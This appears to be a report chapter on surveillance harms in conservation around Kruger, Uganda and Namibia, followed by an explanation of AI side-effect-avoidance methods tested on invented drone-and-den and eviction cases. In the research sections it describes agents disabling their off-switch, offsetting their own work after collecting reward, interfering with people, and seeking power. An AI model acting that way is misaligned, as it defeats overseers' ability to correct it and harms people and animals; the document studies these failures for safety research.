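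The general risk was known before the camera-trap survey, although Simlai said that nobody could have foreseen what camera traps would do to the women's mental health. Three years before the survey, Sandbrook warned in *The social implications of using drones for biodiversity conservation* that drones could invade privacy and cause fear and hostility on the ground, and he called for field research to test this. He cited a survey that asked farmers about the possible use of satellites to check whether they were complying with the law. Most accepted this in principle, but 58% of the Australians and 75% of the British still called it an invasion of their privacy.

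In Mongabay India's *Trishant Simlai on challenging the exploitative nature of conservation surveillance* (2025), Simlai argues that conservationists should use surveillance tools only with the full participation of Indigenous communities.

### Home raids beside Kruger National Park

The most disturbing figures in this field concern armed enforcement, not AI. They come from a survey by the geographer Mbuelo Laura Mashau, published in 2022, of Justicia and Huntingdon, two villages on the border of Kruger National Park in South Africa. Mashau used systematic random sampling, picking respondents at regular intervals from a random starting point. Interviewers used a questionnaire with fixed and open questions, and Mashau checked the answers against observations in the villages.

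In the village of Justicia, 88.7% of respondents reported armed raids on homes, as did 98.7% in Huntingdon, according to *The War on Poaching Has Gone Full Tech Dystopia*, a February 2026 investigation by Schramski, Oluka and Ngwenya. Security personnel ransacked houses searching for wildlife parts. Between 95.4% and 100% of respondents in the two villages said that security forces beat or torture people they suspect of poaching. All respondents in Huntingdon reported killings of suspects inside the park.

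Random selection makes it hard to dismiss these answers as the complaints of a few people with a grudge. But the percentages are shares of people, so they don't show how many raids took place, and some of the events date back about a decade. The answers about killings are weaker evidence than those about raids, because they reflect what residents know or believe about events inside the park, which few of them can have witnessed. Rangers, soldiers and police all operate in the area, so residents may also have blamed one force for what another did. The answers come from only two villages, which can't represent all of Kruger's neighbours.

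A spokesperson for the park told the reporters that South African National Parks (SANParks), which runs it, "is not aware of these allegations" and has jurisdiction only within the park's boundaries. SANParks declined to comment on events along the boundary. Its limited jurisdiction may be a fair answer to the allegations about the raids, if the police or army carried them out, but not to those about the killings, which residents say happened inside the park.

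Technology played a part in what residents described. Helicopters flew low enough over Huntingdon to shake the roofs, and people took the noise as a sign that a raid was coming. Schramski and colleagues write that the forces often acted on surveillance data, but the survey contains no evidence that an algorithm chose which houses to raid. The survey still matters to the designer of an alert system because it describes how the people who would receive the alerts have treated villagers in the past.

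A raid near Kruger shows how little information can lead police to break into a home. Conservation International's *Fenced out of nature* describes how guards at a reserve found a cut in the fence and followed suspicious footprints to a house in a village called Dixie. Four hours later, special operations police broke down the door. It was the wrong house, and they found an elderly man and two women inside, all terrified. A computer's prediction with the same error would have led to the same raid. A prediction can also cover a hundred villages at once, so a single flaw in the software could produce many such mistakes.

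### Number plates and live maps in Kruger and Uganda

The surveillance around Kruger has become more automated since the events in Mashau's survey. Ngwenya's *The green panopticon* describes cameras at park gates that read each car's number plate, log it with the time and place, and flag vehicles linked to an earlier crime. Other cameras on the boundary fence scan both sides of a public highway. South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research developed a platform called CMORE that combines data from sensors and patrols and lets rangers, police and soldiers share intelligence.

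A woman living nearby, whom the reporters call Anika, found that the system had logged her truck twice. She now wonders whether the system would flag her number plate if she drove to a meeting about land rights. Her anxiety is a documented harm and, like the silence at Corbett, doesn't depend on anyone misusing the data. No evidence has emerged that anyone has used the cameras, as she fears, to track people who campaign over land.

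A companion investigation from the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, found that prosecutors in Uganda use EarthRanger in court, where its coordinates can show that a suspect was at a particular place at the time on the charge sheet. Ugandan courts have heard more than 2,500 poaching cases since May 2017 and convicted at least 600 people. Whether using EarthRanger in prosecutions counts as function creep is debatable, because its makers built it to help protect parks and prosecuting poachers is arguably part of that. Using it to follow a village politician would clearly be function creep.

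The same investigation describes the case of Charles Oyaka, a 20-year-old from a village beside Murchison Falls National Park. Rangers arrested him in December 2025 while he was grazing cattle. They said he had entered the park, but he says he was on his family's land. Oyaka reports that rangers beat him at their post and again before they took him to the police. A court released him for lack of evidence, and his father says a clerk then demanded a bribe of about US$135 for the paperwork. The family are now afraid to work in their own garden in case rangers mistake them for trespassers.

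Nothing in Oyaka's account suggests that a sensor led the rangers to him. An accurate record of where they arrested him might even have helped his case, which is a reason to let defendants see the same maps that prosecutors see.

| Claim | Where | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras log the number plates of passing vehicles | Kruger | Documented |
| A resident feels anxious and thinks twice about where she drives | Kruger | Documented for one person |
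| The authorities flag people who attend land-rights meetings | Kruger | Feared |
| Prosecutors use EarthRanger coordinates as evidence | Uganda | Documented |
| Rangers beat people they arrest for trespass | Uganda | Alleged by Oyaka and other residents |
| The state uses EarthRanger to reconstruct villagers' movements | Uganda | Feared |

Schramski and colleagues write that the last of these could happen if parks shared the data widely without legal safeguards. Rosaleen Duffy, who studies the politics of conservation at the University of Sheffield, thinks the fear is reasonable, because state bodies tend to take an interest in everything a "digital dragnet" picks up.

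The Uganda Wildlife Authority rejects this. Its spokesperson, Bashir Hangi, said that its staff keep to the parks and that spying on communities "is not our work". The head of its prosecution unit said that the authority treats any information its devices capture outside a park as confidential, conceding that they sometimes record people there. She also said that only criminals need worry, but Oyaka, whom the court released, had reason to worry too.

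### Militarised conservation and its defenders

*Militarised conservation* is the protection of wildlife with military methods, equipment or personnel. Academics began to study it closely after *Green Militarization* (Lunstrum, 2014) described the trend in Kruger, where SANParks was fighting a surge in rhino poaching. Critics argue that the approach violates people's rights. They also argue that it fails even to protect animals, because it turns neighbours against the park and does nothing about the poverty and loss of land that lead people to poach. *Demilitarizing Conservation* (Dutta, Marijnen and colleagues, 2025) makes both claims, which need different evidence.

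Mashau's survey and the accounts from Uganda support the claim about rights, but the claim about failure is harder to establish. Annecke and Masubelele (2016), one of whom worked for SANParks, predicted that military force in Kruger would bring short-term gains but long-term social harm, which might threaten the survival of protected areas. Neighbours do seem to turn against parks. Mashau found negative attitudes to the park authorities in both villages, and a councillor near Murchison Falls says residents are threatening to block roads and stop selling food to the wildlife authority's staff. Nobody has shown how many more animals die because of such hostility, or how many would have died under lighter policing.

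Johan Jooste, a retired major general who ran security in South Africa's national parks from 2012 to 2020, is the approach's chief defender. He calls militarisation "a professional response to necessity". His rangers faced armed poachers daily, and he feared it might already be too late for Kruger's rhinos. Valoi, in *Kruger's contested borderlands*, puts the park's losses between 2010 and about 2018 at 3,960 rhinos. ENACT, a research programme on organised crime in Africa, counts 2,707 rhino poaching incidents across the continent from 2018 to 2021, 90% of them in South Africa.

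Jooste also argues that surveillance reduces violence. Early warning and tracking were meant to help rangers avoid surprise encounters and gunfights with poachers. This benefit is plausible, and critics of surveillance seldom weigh it. Hangi makes a similar case for Uganda, where "someone who wants ivory comes with guns" and rebel groups have tried to use border parks as bases. He adds that the authority returns 20% of park entry fees to local communities and trains its staff in human rights.

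*An Appraisal of Green Militarization to Protect Rhinoceroses in Kruger National Park* (Jooste and Ferreira, 2018) questions how well critics have shown that militarisation alienates neighbours, and suggests that it may even have reduced crime around the park. Jooste and Ferreira, an ecologist, both worked for SANParks, the organisation they were defending, but some residents agree with them. A community leader near Kruger told Schramski and colleagues that tighter security had made some people feel "safer and freer", although he complained that the police question suspects and release them without telling anyone why. Cattle farmers beside the park told the Mail & Guardian that they fear poachers will take their animals to sell with the bushmeat.

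Opinion is also divided in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, where several armed groups fight over land. Mongabay's *Militarized conservation* (2023) found that armed guards bring violence to some people, often those who enter parks on their ancestral land, and protection to others. A single "community" rating in an AI system's objective would average both groups, so it could be near zero in a place where one family feels safer because of the patrols while its neighbors are hiding from them.

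The defenders are persuasive about patrols inside a park, where a ranger who may meet armed men needs weapons, a radio and some warning. Their case for raids on village homes is much weaker. Rangers cited by Valoi say that poachers who crossed from Mozambique killed about 90% of the rhinos that Kruger lost. If the rangers were right, poachers from South African villages killed at most about a tenth, yet in Huntingdon, one such village, almost every respondent reported raids. Jooste says he told his rangers that nobody should ever be able to accuse them of abusing their authority outside the park. Mashau's respondents made that accusation, though it may concern other forces as well as Jooste's.

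### Residents as informants in Namibia

Some conservationists hope to avoid these problems by enlisting residents. People who live near rhinos see strangers and hear rumours long before a patrol does, so programmes ask them to pass on what they know. Schneider, Muntifering and Sullivan, in *Community-based conservation surveillance* (2025), studied how this works in north-west Namibia, which has a long tradition of community conservation. Residents there manage wildlife through conservancies and share the income. Schneider lived in the area for most of a year from April 2018 and carried out 81 interviews, with 48 residents who did not work for conservation organisations, 22 rangers and 11 senior conservationists.

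The interviews contained 300 remarks about why people do or don't report illegal hunting, and 175 of them explained silence.

| Reasons for reporting | Remarks | Reasons for silence | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is morally right | 55 | Loyalty to the community | 49 |
| Money or a job | 38 | Reporting is itself immoral | 40 |
| It improves security | 12 | It destroys trust | 19 |
| Pressure or threats | 10 | It depends on the animal | 18 |
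| Securing scarce water or grazing | 7 | Fear of retaliation | 17 |
| Trust in officials | 3 | Distrust of officials, hunger and other reasons | 32 |

These figures count remarks, so talkative people add more to them than quiet ones. The quotations are more revealing. A farmer called Jan first praised the agreement to protect wildlife, then admitted that if he killed a springbok he and his friend would "eat it, and keep quiet about it". Many rangers said they ignore neighbours who hunt for the pot. A charity that protects rhinos noted in its plans that very few residents, if any, reported suspicious behaviour before a killing. From 2012 to 2018, the only people arrested for rhino poaching in the area were caught in the act.

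Rewards did little to change this and created risks of their own. One poster offered a million Namibian dollars, about US$55,000, in large type, but the small print promised only "a share" of it, and only if a report led to a conviction. A local teacher said some residents had heard of a reward of 50,000 Namibian dollars and expected a share even for reporting someone who had killed a springbok or a zebra. Others had a motive to report their rivals, because water and grazing are scarce and a farmer whose rival goes to prison has more of both. Informants risk ostracism, violence and witchcraft, which many residents believe in and fear.

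Schneider and colleagues conclude that rewards work poorly and recommend that conservationists rely on information people volunteer because they trust the authorities. A survey they cite, of 2,300 people in the Great Limpopo Transfrontier Park, also found that trust and local morals mattered and money did not. But interviews with rangers in Uganda suggested that benefits do encourage reporting, so the question is open. The Namibian interviews are also several years old. Schneider and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that residents have passed on more information since about 2019, although they can't say how useful that information is.

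A wildlife crime expert told Schneider that informants report people on the edge of a community but never those at its core. A predictive model trained on their tips would associate poaching with outsiders and unpopular families, because well-connected hunters would be missing from the data. The bias would then reinforce itself, as it does with patrol records.

Schneider and colleagues also question whether the surveillance is worthwhile. If neighbours think informing is wrong and it can turn them against one another, paying people to inform is probably unethical. They suggest that officials might tolerate some hunting of small game for food, and that communities should control any programme described as community-based. One of them, Muntifering, works for a Namibian rhino charity and so has a stake in protecting the animals.

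### The technology, the institution or both

Most of the violence would remain if the devices disappeared, which suggests that they are not its main cause. In Dixie, the reserve's guards followed footprints to the wrong house before police broke down its door, and the informants in Namibia needed no equipment. Mushonga found that residents suffered violence in Zimbabwe's state forests even though the paramilitary unit patrolling the forests had little military equipment. Smidt (2022), in *Beyond Militarized Conservation*, traces harm suffered by Kruger's own rangers to the way the park organises police work, and argues that the debate has focused too much on military methods. Paul Renaut of the campaign group Survival International told Schramski and colleagues that authorities were evicting Indigenous people for conservation long before they had drones, and that new tools reinforce the old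 strategy.

The silence at Corbett is different because the women had gone into the forest to be where nobody watched them, and a camera was enough to end that, even if a careful scientist ran it and deleted every picture of a person. An honest institution could have moved the camera or asked the women where to put it, but good behaviour alone couldn't have made the camera harmless. The loss of privacy also depends on the device, since a ranger who sees a woman in the bushes has no photograph to share.

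Function creep requires a store of data and somebody who is free to put it to a new use. Better technology makes the store larger and easier to search, so the rules on who may use it matter more. In South Africa, those rules are weak where they are most needed. Nerushka Bowan, a technology lawyer, told Ngwenya that the country's data-protection law allows exemptions for security and research. The law requires an explanation when an automated decision affects somebody, but it doesn't directly cover the risk that a system misidentifies somebody or leads to a false accusation.

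Residents can't easily find out which rules apply to them. Ngwenya's team filed formal requests with four South African agencies, asking who controls the surveillance data and who can access it. None had released any records when the article appeared, and SANParks told the reporters that details of its surveillance technology were "highly confidential". So Anika can't check whether anyone would look at her number plate if she drove to the meeting.

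## General methods for avoiding side effects, tested on conservation cases

Flight trials and interviews reveal some harms, but no designer can list them all. Between 2017 and 2021, AI researchers proposed several methods that don't need a complete list. Some penalise an *agent*, an AI system that chooses its own actions, for changing the world more than its task requires. Others have the agent estimate what somebody else wants. The researchers tested most of these methods in *gridworlds*, small simulations made of squares, where the harm might be a broken vase or a box stuck in a corner.

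None of these experiments involved wildlife or evicted communities. The conservation cases below are therefore reasoning, not published results, and their numbers are invented.

### A den on the shortest route

Suppose a drone has to reach a survey area behind a ridge. The direct route takes three minutes and passes low over a den where a bear is resting with her cubs. A detour takes five minutes and stays out of earshot. The drone loses one point per minute, so it scores −3 on the direct route and −5 on the detour. After either route, it surveys for twenty minutes and lands.

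If the drone flies over the den, the bear's heart rate doubles and returns to normal ten minutes later, much as the wild bears' rates usually did in Minnesota. She doesn't move, so a camera would record nothing unusual. The drone takes this direct route under its original objective. A general method succeeds here if it makes the detour worth losing two points, even though nobody has mentioned bears.

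### Relative reachability

An *impact penalty* is a term that designers subtract from the reward in proportion to how far the agent has changed the world from a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as:

total reward = *r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *b*)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the present state of the world, *b* is the baseline state, *d* is the distance between them and *β* is the weight of the penalty. Their measure of distance, *relative reachability*, is:

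*d*(*s*; *b*) = the average, over all states *x*, of max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

*R*(*s*; *x*) is how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. If it needs *n* steps, *R* is *γ*ⁿ, where *γ* is a discount factor of at most 1. The agent is penalized for every state of the world that it has made unreachable or moved further away, and gets no reward for bringing other states closer.

Because relative reachability averages over all states, its penalty grows with the damage. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so the penalty was the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In one gridworld, the agent had to push a box aside to reach its goal and could not restore the starting position whichever way it pushed. With the older measure, it pushed the box into a corner, where it could never be moved again, while with relative reachability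 it took a slightly longer path and left the box movable.

The den example has three possible states: the bear is calm, she is alarmed, or she has abandoned the den for good. These states leave out the drone's own position, and each step lasts one minute. A ten-minute fright puts the calm state ten steps away, so with *γ* at 0.99 its reachability falls from 1 to 0.904. Averaging this drop over the three states gives a penalty of 0.032. The detour lowers the drone's score by two points, so the drone takes it only if *β* is above 63.

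| Effect of the flight | Penalty if *γ* = 1 | Penalty if *γ* = 0.99 | *β* needed for the detour if *γ* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for 10 minutes | 0 | 0.03 | 63 |
| Alarm for 3.5 hours | 0 | 0.29 | 7 |
| Den abandoned for good | 0.67 | 0.66 | 3 |

When *γ* is 1, temporary stress adds no penalty, however large *β* is. Krakovna and colleagues note that this version penalises only irreversible changes. The discounted version penalises temporary stress according to how long it lasts, not how severe it is, so ten minutes of terror add the same penalty as ten minutes of mild alertness. Setting *β* at 63 would also make the drone about twenty times as cautious as needed to prevent abandoned dens, and it might then leave most of its work undone.

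The table also depends on "alarmed" being one of the states. If the drone's model of the world contains only terrain, position and battery, no value of *β* will protect the bear.

### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measure change by its effect on how well the agent could pursue other goals it might have had. The designer supplies these auxiliary goals. For each goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible.

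penalty(*s*, *a*) = the sum, over all goals *i*, of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|

new reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

*R* is the reward for the task and *λ* sets the degree of caution. The scale is the total the agent could earn on the auxiliary goals after doing nothing for one step, so the units of those goals don't matter. The penalty applies to any action that makes the agent better or worse at pursuing other goals. It covers gains because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes more capable but harder to correct.

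The method is based on the idea that designers will notice mistakes and correct the objective, but that a correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed something the corrected objective needs. The auxiliary goals can be random because many goals depend on the same things. Spilt paint, for instance, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. Turner and colleagues used 30 random goals in their main tests but found that five were enough.

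The full version, which plans ahead using a model of the world, avoided all five side effects tested: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. Relative reachability failed on the off-switch and the vase. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass with their choice of baseline and a penalty on gains. With *λ* above 1, their own agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode and left it unable to achieve any other goal.

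In the den case, each *Q*ᵢ measures what the drone itself could do. Frightening the bear hardly affects the drone's ability to photograph the ridge or fly home. The penalty rises only if some auxiliary goal depends on the bear being calm, such as filming the family at rest within the next ten minutes. Turner and colleagues speculate that a few relevant goals would work well in complex settings. A park could add such a goal deliberately, but someone would first have to anticipate that the drone might disturb the bear.

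If "doing nothing" means staying on the ground, the detour could even count as the larger impact, because two extra minutes in the air use battery and leave the drone less able to pursue every other goal.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, later described the problem as a game in which a person tells the AI its objective only after it has begun to act. The AI therefore does best by preparing for a range of plausible objectives. On that account, the bear's stress matters only if the person might care about it.

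### The future-tasks method

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because the agent may have more work to do in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. They add a reward for keeping later tasks possible:

extra reward(*s*) = *β* × *D*(*s*) × the sum, over all tasks *i*, of *F*(*i*) × *V*ᵢ(*s*)

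*F*(*i*) is the probability that task *i* comes next. *V*ᵢ(*s*) is *γ*ⁿ if the agent would need *n* steps to complete that task from *s*. *D*(*s*) is 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − *γ* until then, because 1 − *γ* stands for the chance that the task ends at any given step.

On its own, this reward gives the agent a reason to stop people from using things up. If a person is about to eat some food, the agent may take it away to keep future tasks involving the food possible. To prevent this, the researchers compare the agent with an imaginary one that followed a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing. The real agent earns the reward for a future task only if both agents complete it, so it gains nothing by saving what would have disappeared anyway.

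The table gives the average number of interferences (in the sushi test) or side effects (in the others) per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
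| The same, approximated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method worked perfectly on four puzzles but could not run on the fifth, even though it had only three boxes. The approximation ran but still left about one box stuck per episode. A reserve has far more possible states than any of these puzzles.

When actions have predictable results, the method with a baseline gives the same incentives as relative reachability, so the calculation for the den also applies here. The main practical difference is *F*. A park could make "photograph an undisturbed family at this den" a likely future task, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning *F* from human feedback. Either way, the den's protection would depend on people having thought about dens.

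### What "doing nothing" means

The choice of baseline can create harms of its own, and each of the three baselines in these experiments has a known failure.

The simplest baseline for measuring side effects is the starting state of the world. In the sushi test, a dish moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and agents using this baseline took the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it. A drone in a reserve using the same baseline could likewise chase a lion away from an antelope, because the antelope's death would be an irreversible change.

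The second baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. It removes that incentive but can give the agent a reason to undo its own work after collecting the reward, which is called *offsetting*. Some agents saved a vase from falling off the end of a conveyor belt, collected the reward, then put the vase back so that it broke as it would have without them. A drone rewarded for driving elephants out of a maize field might drive them back in after collecting its reward.

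The third, *stepwise inaction*, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This prevents offsetting, and in 2018 Krakovna and colleagues counted it among the best choices, provided the agent also simulates delayed effects. By 2020 they had found a flaw. Suppose an agent opens its front door to go shopping, and the wind will break a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door, but afterwards it has no reason to close it. They now recommend comparing with inaction from the beginning.

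Doing nothing may also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. A stepwise baseline would include that crash, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling something inside the car. A drone that does nothing in mid-air hovers. Once it is above the den, the stepwise baseline has it hovering over a frightened bear, so it receives no penalty for staying there.

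### Tests in larger worlds and on language models

Researchers knew early on that gridworlds were too simple. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a larger test environment with complex moving patterns, and called avoiding side effects "a large and unsolved problem". *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. A single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to complete its task and avoid many side effects with modest overhead. This is the best evidence that the idea works beyond simple puzzles, although SafeLife's patterns follow fixed rules and, unlike animals, don't suffer.

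*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its method accepts any scoring function in place of *Q*ᵢ and adjusts *λ* during use. *λ* rises after each recorded harm and falls after each harmless action, until harm occurs about as often as the user has specified. In tests on coding tasks and games, the rate of harm closely matched the target. But the method needs somebody or something to record the harm. If nobody measures the bear's heart rate, every flight over the den counts as harmless, so *λ* falls and the drone becomes less cautious.

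*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm an absent team. A penalty on such harm cut the share of risky favours that caused it from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of all favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of what the agents' earlier changes had broken seemed to work better, helping them choose safer ways to grant a favour. To produce similar reports, a park would have to set up a way of detecting harm to bears, equivalent to the tests that already detect faults in software.

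### Agents that count what happens to others

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, drop the idea of measuring change by what the agent itself can still do. Their agent's reward on finishing its task depends on how well others can expect to do afterwards:

final reward = *α*₁ × *r*₁ + *γ* × *α*₂ × the sum, over all *V*, of *P*(*V*) × *V*(*s*)

*r*₁ is the agent's own reward, and *s* is the state in which it finishes. Each *V* is one possible account of how much reward others will collect from then on, and *P*(*V*) is the probability that this account is right. The "caring coefficients" *α*₁ and *α*₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to everyone else's. If *α*₂ is zero, the agent ignores the others' reward.

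In one gridworld, two agents need the same key to finish their tasks. With *α*₂ at zero, the first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by only one point and raises the second's by 90, so even a small *α*₂, anything above about 0.011, makes the first agent return it.

In another example, which closely resembles the den case, Alice has a garden on the shortest path to an exit and loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. Walkers lose one point per step. An agent that gives Alice no weight walks through the garden, and one that gives her a weight of 1 goes around it. With a weight of 10, the agent gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which also forces a third party, Bob, to take the longer route. A drone that gave bears that much weight might use its siren to keep berry pickers away from the den. Alamdari,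 Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, suggest giving more weight to those who are worst off, but how to weigh bears against berry pickers is a separate question.

Suppose the bear's expected future is worth 0 if the drone leaves her alone and −10 if it flies over her. The drone then takes the detour whenever *α*₂ exceeds 0.2. This is the right result, but it depends entirely on the −10, which the method doesn't supply. If the designer's model of the bear includes only food and survival, it rates both routes as equally good for her, and the drone takes the short one. A model based on visible behaviour fails in the same way, because she never leaves the den.

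The formula can also miss temporary harm, because it evaluates the bear's prospects only when the drone finishes. By the end of a twenty-minute survey she is calm again, so even a perfect model of her future would show no loss. Alamdari and colleagues have another version that counts others' rewards as they occur, which would include the ten minutes of alarm.

They acknowledge that they have not worked out how to obtain a realistic model of others, and that different parties' rewards may be on different scales. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) proposes a shortcut in which the agent imagines itself in the other's place and assumes that the other values some of the same things. That may work for two robots that both need a key, but a drone that loses points for time and battery would conclude that a resting bear is wasting time. The drone needs a separate model of the bear, built from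 evidence such as heart rates and choice tests.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

In *inverse reward design*, the agent treats the objective it receives as a clue to what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose objectives that work well in the places they had in mind:

*P*(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(*β* × expected true reward in the training environment)

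The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and *β* now represents how good the agent assumes the designer is at writing objectives. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each possible true objective is, given the stated one. If two objectives would have produced the same behaviour in training, the stated objective gives no reason to prefer either.

In "Lavaland", a test of this idea, a designer trained a robot on dirt and grass, then sent it to a map where 5% of the ground was lava, which the objective did not mention. A robot that took its objective literally often drove into the lava. A robot that considered every objective consistent with its training, and planned for the worst of them, mostly avoided the lava.

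This method handles the den better than any of the impact penalties. Suppose the designers tested the drone only over farmland without dens. A penalty of 0, 5 or 20 points for flying over a den would have made no difference there, so all three remain plausible. In the worst case, the direct route scores −23 and the detour scores −5. The drone takes the detour, even without a model of the bear, because it has no information that flying over dens is safe.

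The method works only if three conditions hold. First, the possible objectives must include one that penalises flying over dens. Second, the drone must recognise that a den is unfamiliar. In Lavaland, the method did worse when the robot used a classifier trained only on familiar terrain, which sometimes labelled lava as the target. A drone's classifier could similarly label a den as rock. Third, the test flights must not have included dens. If the designers tested the drone over twenty dens and never added a penalty, it would reasonably infer that they didn't mind.

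The caution is also indiscriminate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, and suggest that it should ask the designer about unfamiliar things. An anti-poaching drone that avoids everything new would also avoid an unfamiliar type of snare.

### Reading preferences from the landscape

A robot that enters a room and finds an intact vase in a busy spot can guess that people have been walking round it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, built a method on this idea. They assume that a place where people have been acting is "already optimized for what humans want". Their algorithm considers every history that could have led to the present state *s*₀ and adds up the probabilities:

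*P*(*s*₀ | *θ*) = the sum of the probabilities of all histories ending in *s*₀, if people had preferences *θ*

It then picks the *θ* that makes the present state most likely and adds the result to the stated objective. Unlike an impact penalty, this can reveal changes that people want. In one test, the robot saw that someone had used a battery to keep a toy train running, so it fetched another when the train needed one. Relative reachability treated the used battery as damage.

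The method failed when the vase stood far from any path the previous person would have taken. The robot broke the vase because it had survived only by being out of the way, which was no evidence that anyone cared about it. Likewise, the survival of a den on a remote cliff is no evidence that anyone cares about the den. The result improved when the robot did not know where the person had started, because it then had to consider more paths, including some that would have broken the vase.

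*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots, recovering a specific skill from a single snapshot. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that sees a clean, untrodden carpet and can infer that people have deliberately kept off it. That inference is sensible in a house where people were free to walk on the carpet.

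### A valley emptied by eviction

Now suppose a park authority evicted forty families from a valley thirty years ago, and guards have kept them out since. A drone patrols the boundary and uses a loudspeaker to turn people back. One family is walking in to tend its graves.

If the baseline is the valley as the drone first found it, the families' absence counts as normal and their return as a disturbance. If they started to rebuild a house, the drone could have a reason to stop them, as the agent had with the sushi. A baseline of inaction is fairer. The family would have reached the graves if the drone had done nothing, so turning them back counts as an effect of the drone. But the family could try again the next day, so a penalty on irreversible change would be zero. And if guards further in would have stopped them anyway, the drone has changed almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues say that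 bad outcomes that would have happened by default don't count as the agent's side effects.

A designer could set the baseline at the year before the eviction. The families' absence would then count as a change, but so would thirty years of forest growth and any animals that have returned. Choosing the year is a value judgement about whose losses count.

A considerate agent would take the families into account if the designer included them among the affected parties. But one variant counts only losses relative to the start, when the families had already lost their homes, so it would not reward the drone for letting them in. Under inverse reward design, a drone tested over the empty valley might treat people as unfamiliar and keep away from them, so it would not use the loudspeaker on them. But inverse reward design tries to estimate the authority's true objective, so if the authority wants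 the families kept out, a better estimate will make things worse for them.

Inferring preferences from the landscape could do the most harm, because the drone may mistake the families' eviction for a choice to leave. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to the families wanting to live in the valley and wanting to stay away. If they had been free to choose, the valley would be empty 5% of the time if they wanted to live there and 90% of the time if they wanted to stay away. After finding the valley empty, the drone raises the probability that they want to stay away to about 95%. If it also starts with a 50% chance that somebody forced them out, that probability is 64%. If it knows about the eviction, the probability stays at 50%, because the valley would be empty whatever the families wanted.

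Shah and colleagues found that the longer a vase had apparently survived, the more strongly their algorithm inferred that people wanted it intact. By the same logic, if a drone has no information about the guards, its mistaken inference would be stronger after thirty empty years than after three.

The inference might be correct about the park authority, since the empty valley does reflect what it wanted. The algorithm assumes a single person with a single set of preferences, but Shah and colleagues suggest that later versions could model several people with different goals, and that a robot could ask its user when the inferred and stated preferences conflict. In this valley the user is the park authority, so the drone would be asking the body that carried out the eviction.

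## Drones that measure and limit the disturbance they cause

The general methods protect a bear in her den only if somebody has already included bears in the drone's model or its list of possible objectives. A more direct remedy is to specify the disturbance explicitly in the *controller*, the software that determines how the drone moves. *Some Problems of Deployment and Navigation of Civilian Aerial Drones* (2021), for example, proposes a measure of the visual disturbance a drone causes when watching animals from close up.

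CineWild, a 2025 system, keeps a filming drone away from an animal and uses a zoom lens to get the picture. Another 2025 system, a monitor built at Ohio State University, detects raised heads in a herd and warns the pilot. Neither system has yet controlled a drone near a live animal.

### How CineWild decides where to fly

Pueyo, Caballero and colleagues (2025), in *CineWild*, describe a controller for wildlife documentaries. Every 0.4 seconds it plans the next two seconds of flight, choosing the movements of the drone, the camera mount and the zoom lens that give the lowest total cost:

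cost = closeness + visibility + abrupt motion + poor framing + wrong viewpoint

The first three terms protect the animal, and the last two describe the shot the film-maker requested. There are also two hard constraints.

| Part | What it does | Setting for a giraffe |
|---|---|---|
| No-fly distance | Forbids the drone to come any closer | 5 m |
| Closeness cost | Rises as the drone moves inside the distance at which its noise may disturb the animal | 20 m |
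| Field-of-view rule | Forbids the drone to enter the animal's view within a set range, and adds a cost for flying just outside that view | 12 m |
| Motion cost | Rises with the square of the drone's acceleration, because hard acceleration makes more noise | no distance |

If *d* is the drone's distance from the animal and *D* is the noise distance, the closeness cost is:

inside *D*: *w* × (*k* × (*D* − *d*)² + 1)

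outside *D*: *w* × e^(−(*d* − *D*)/2)

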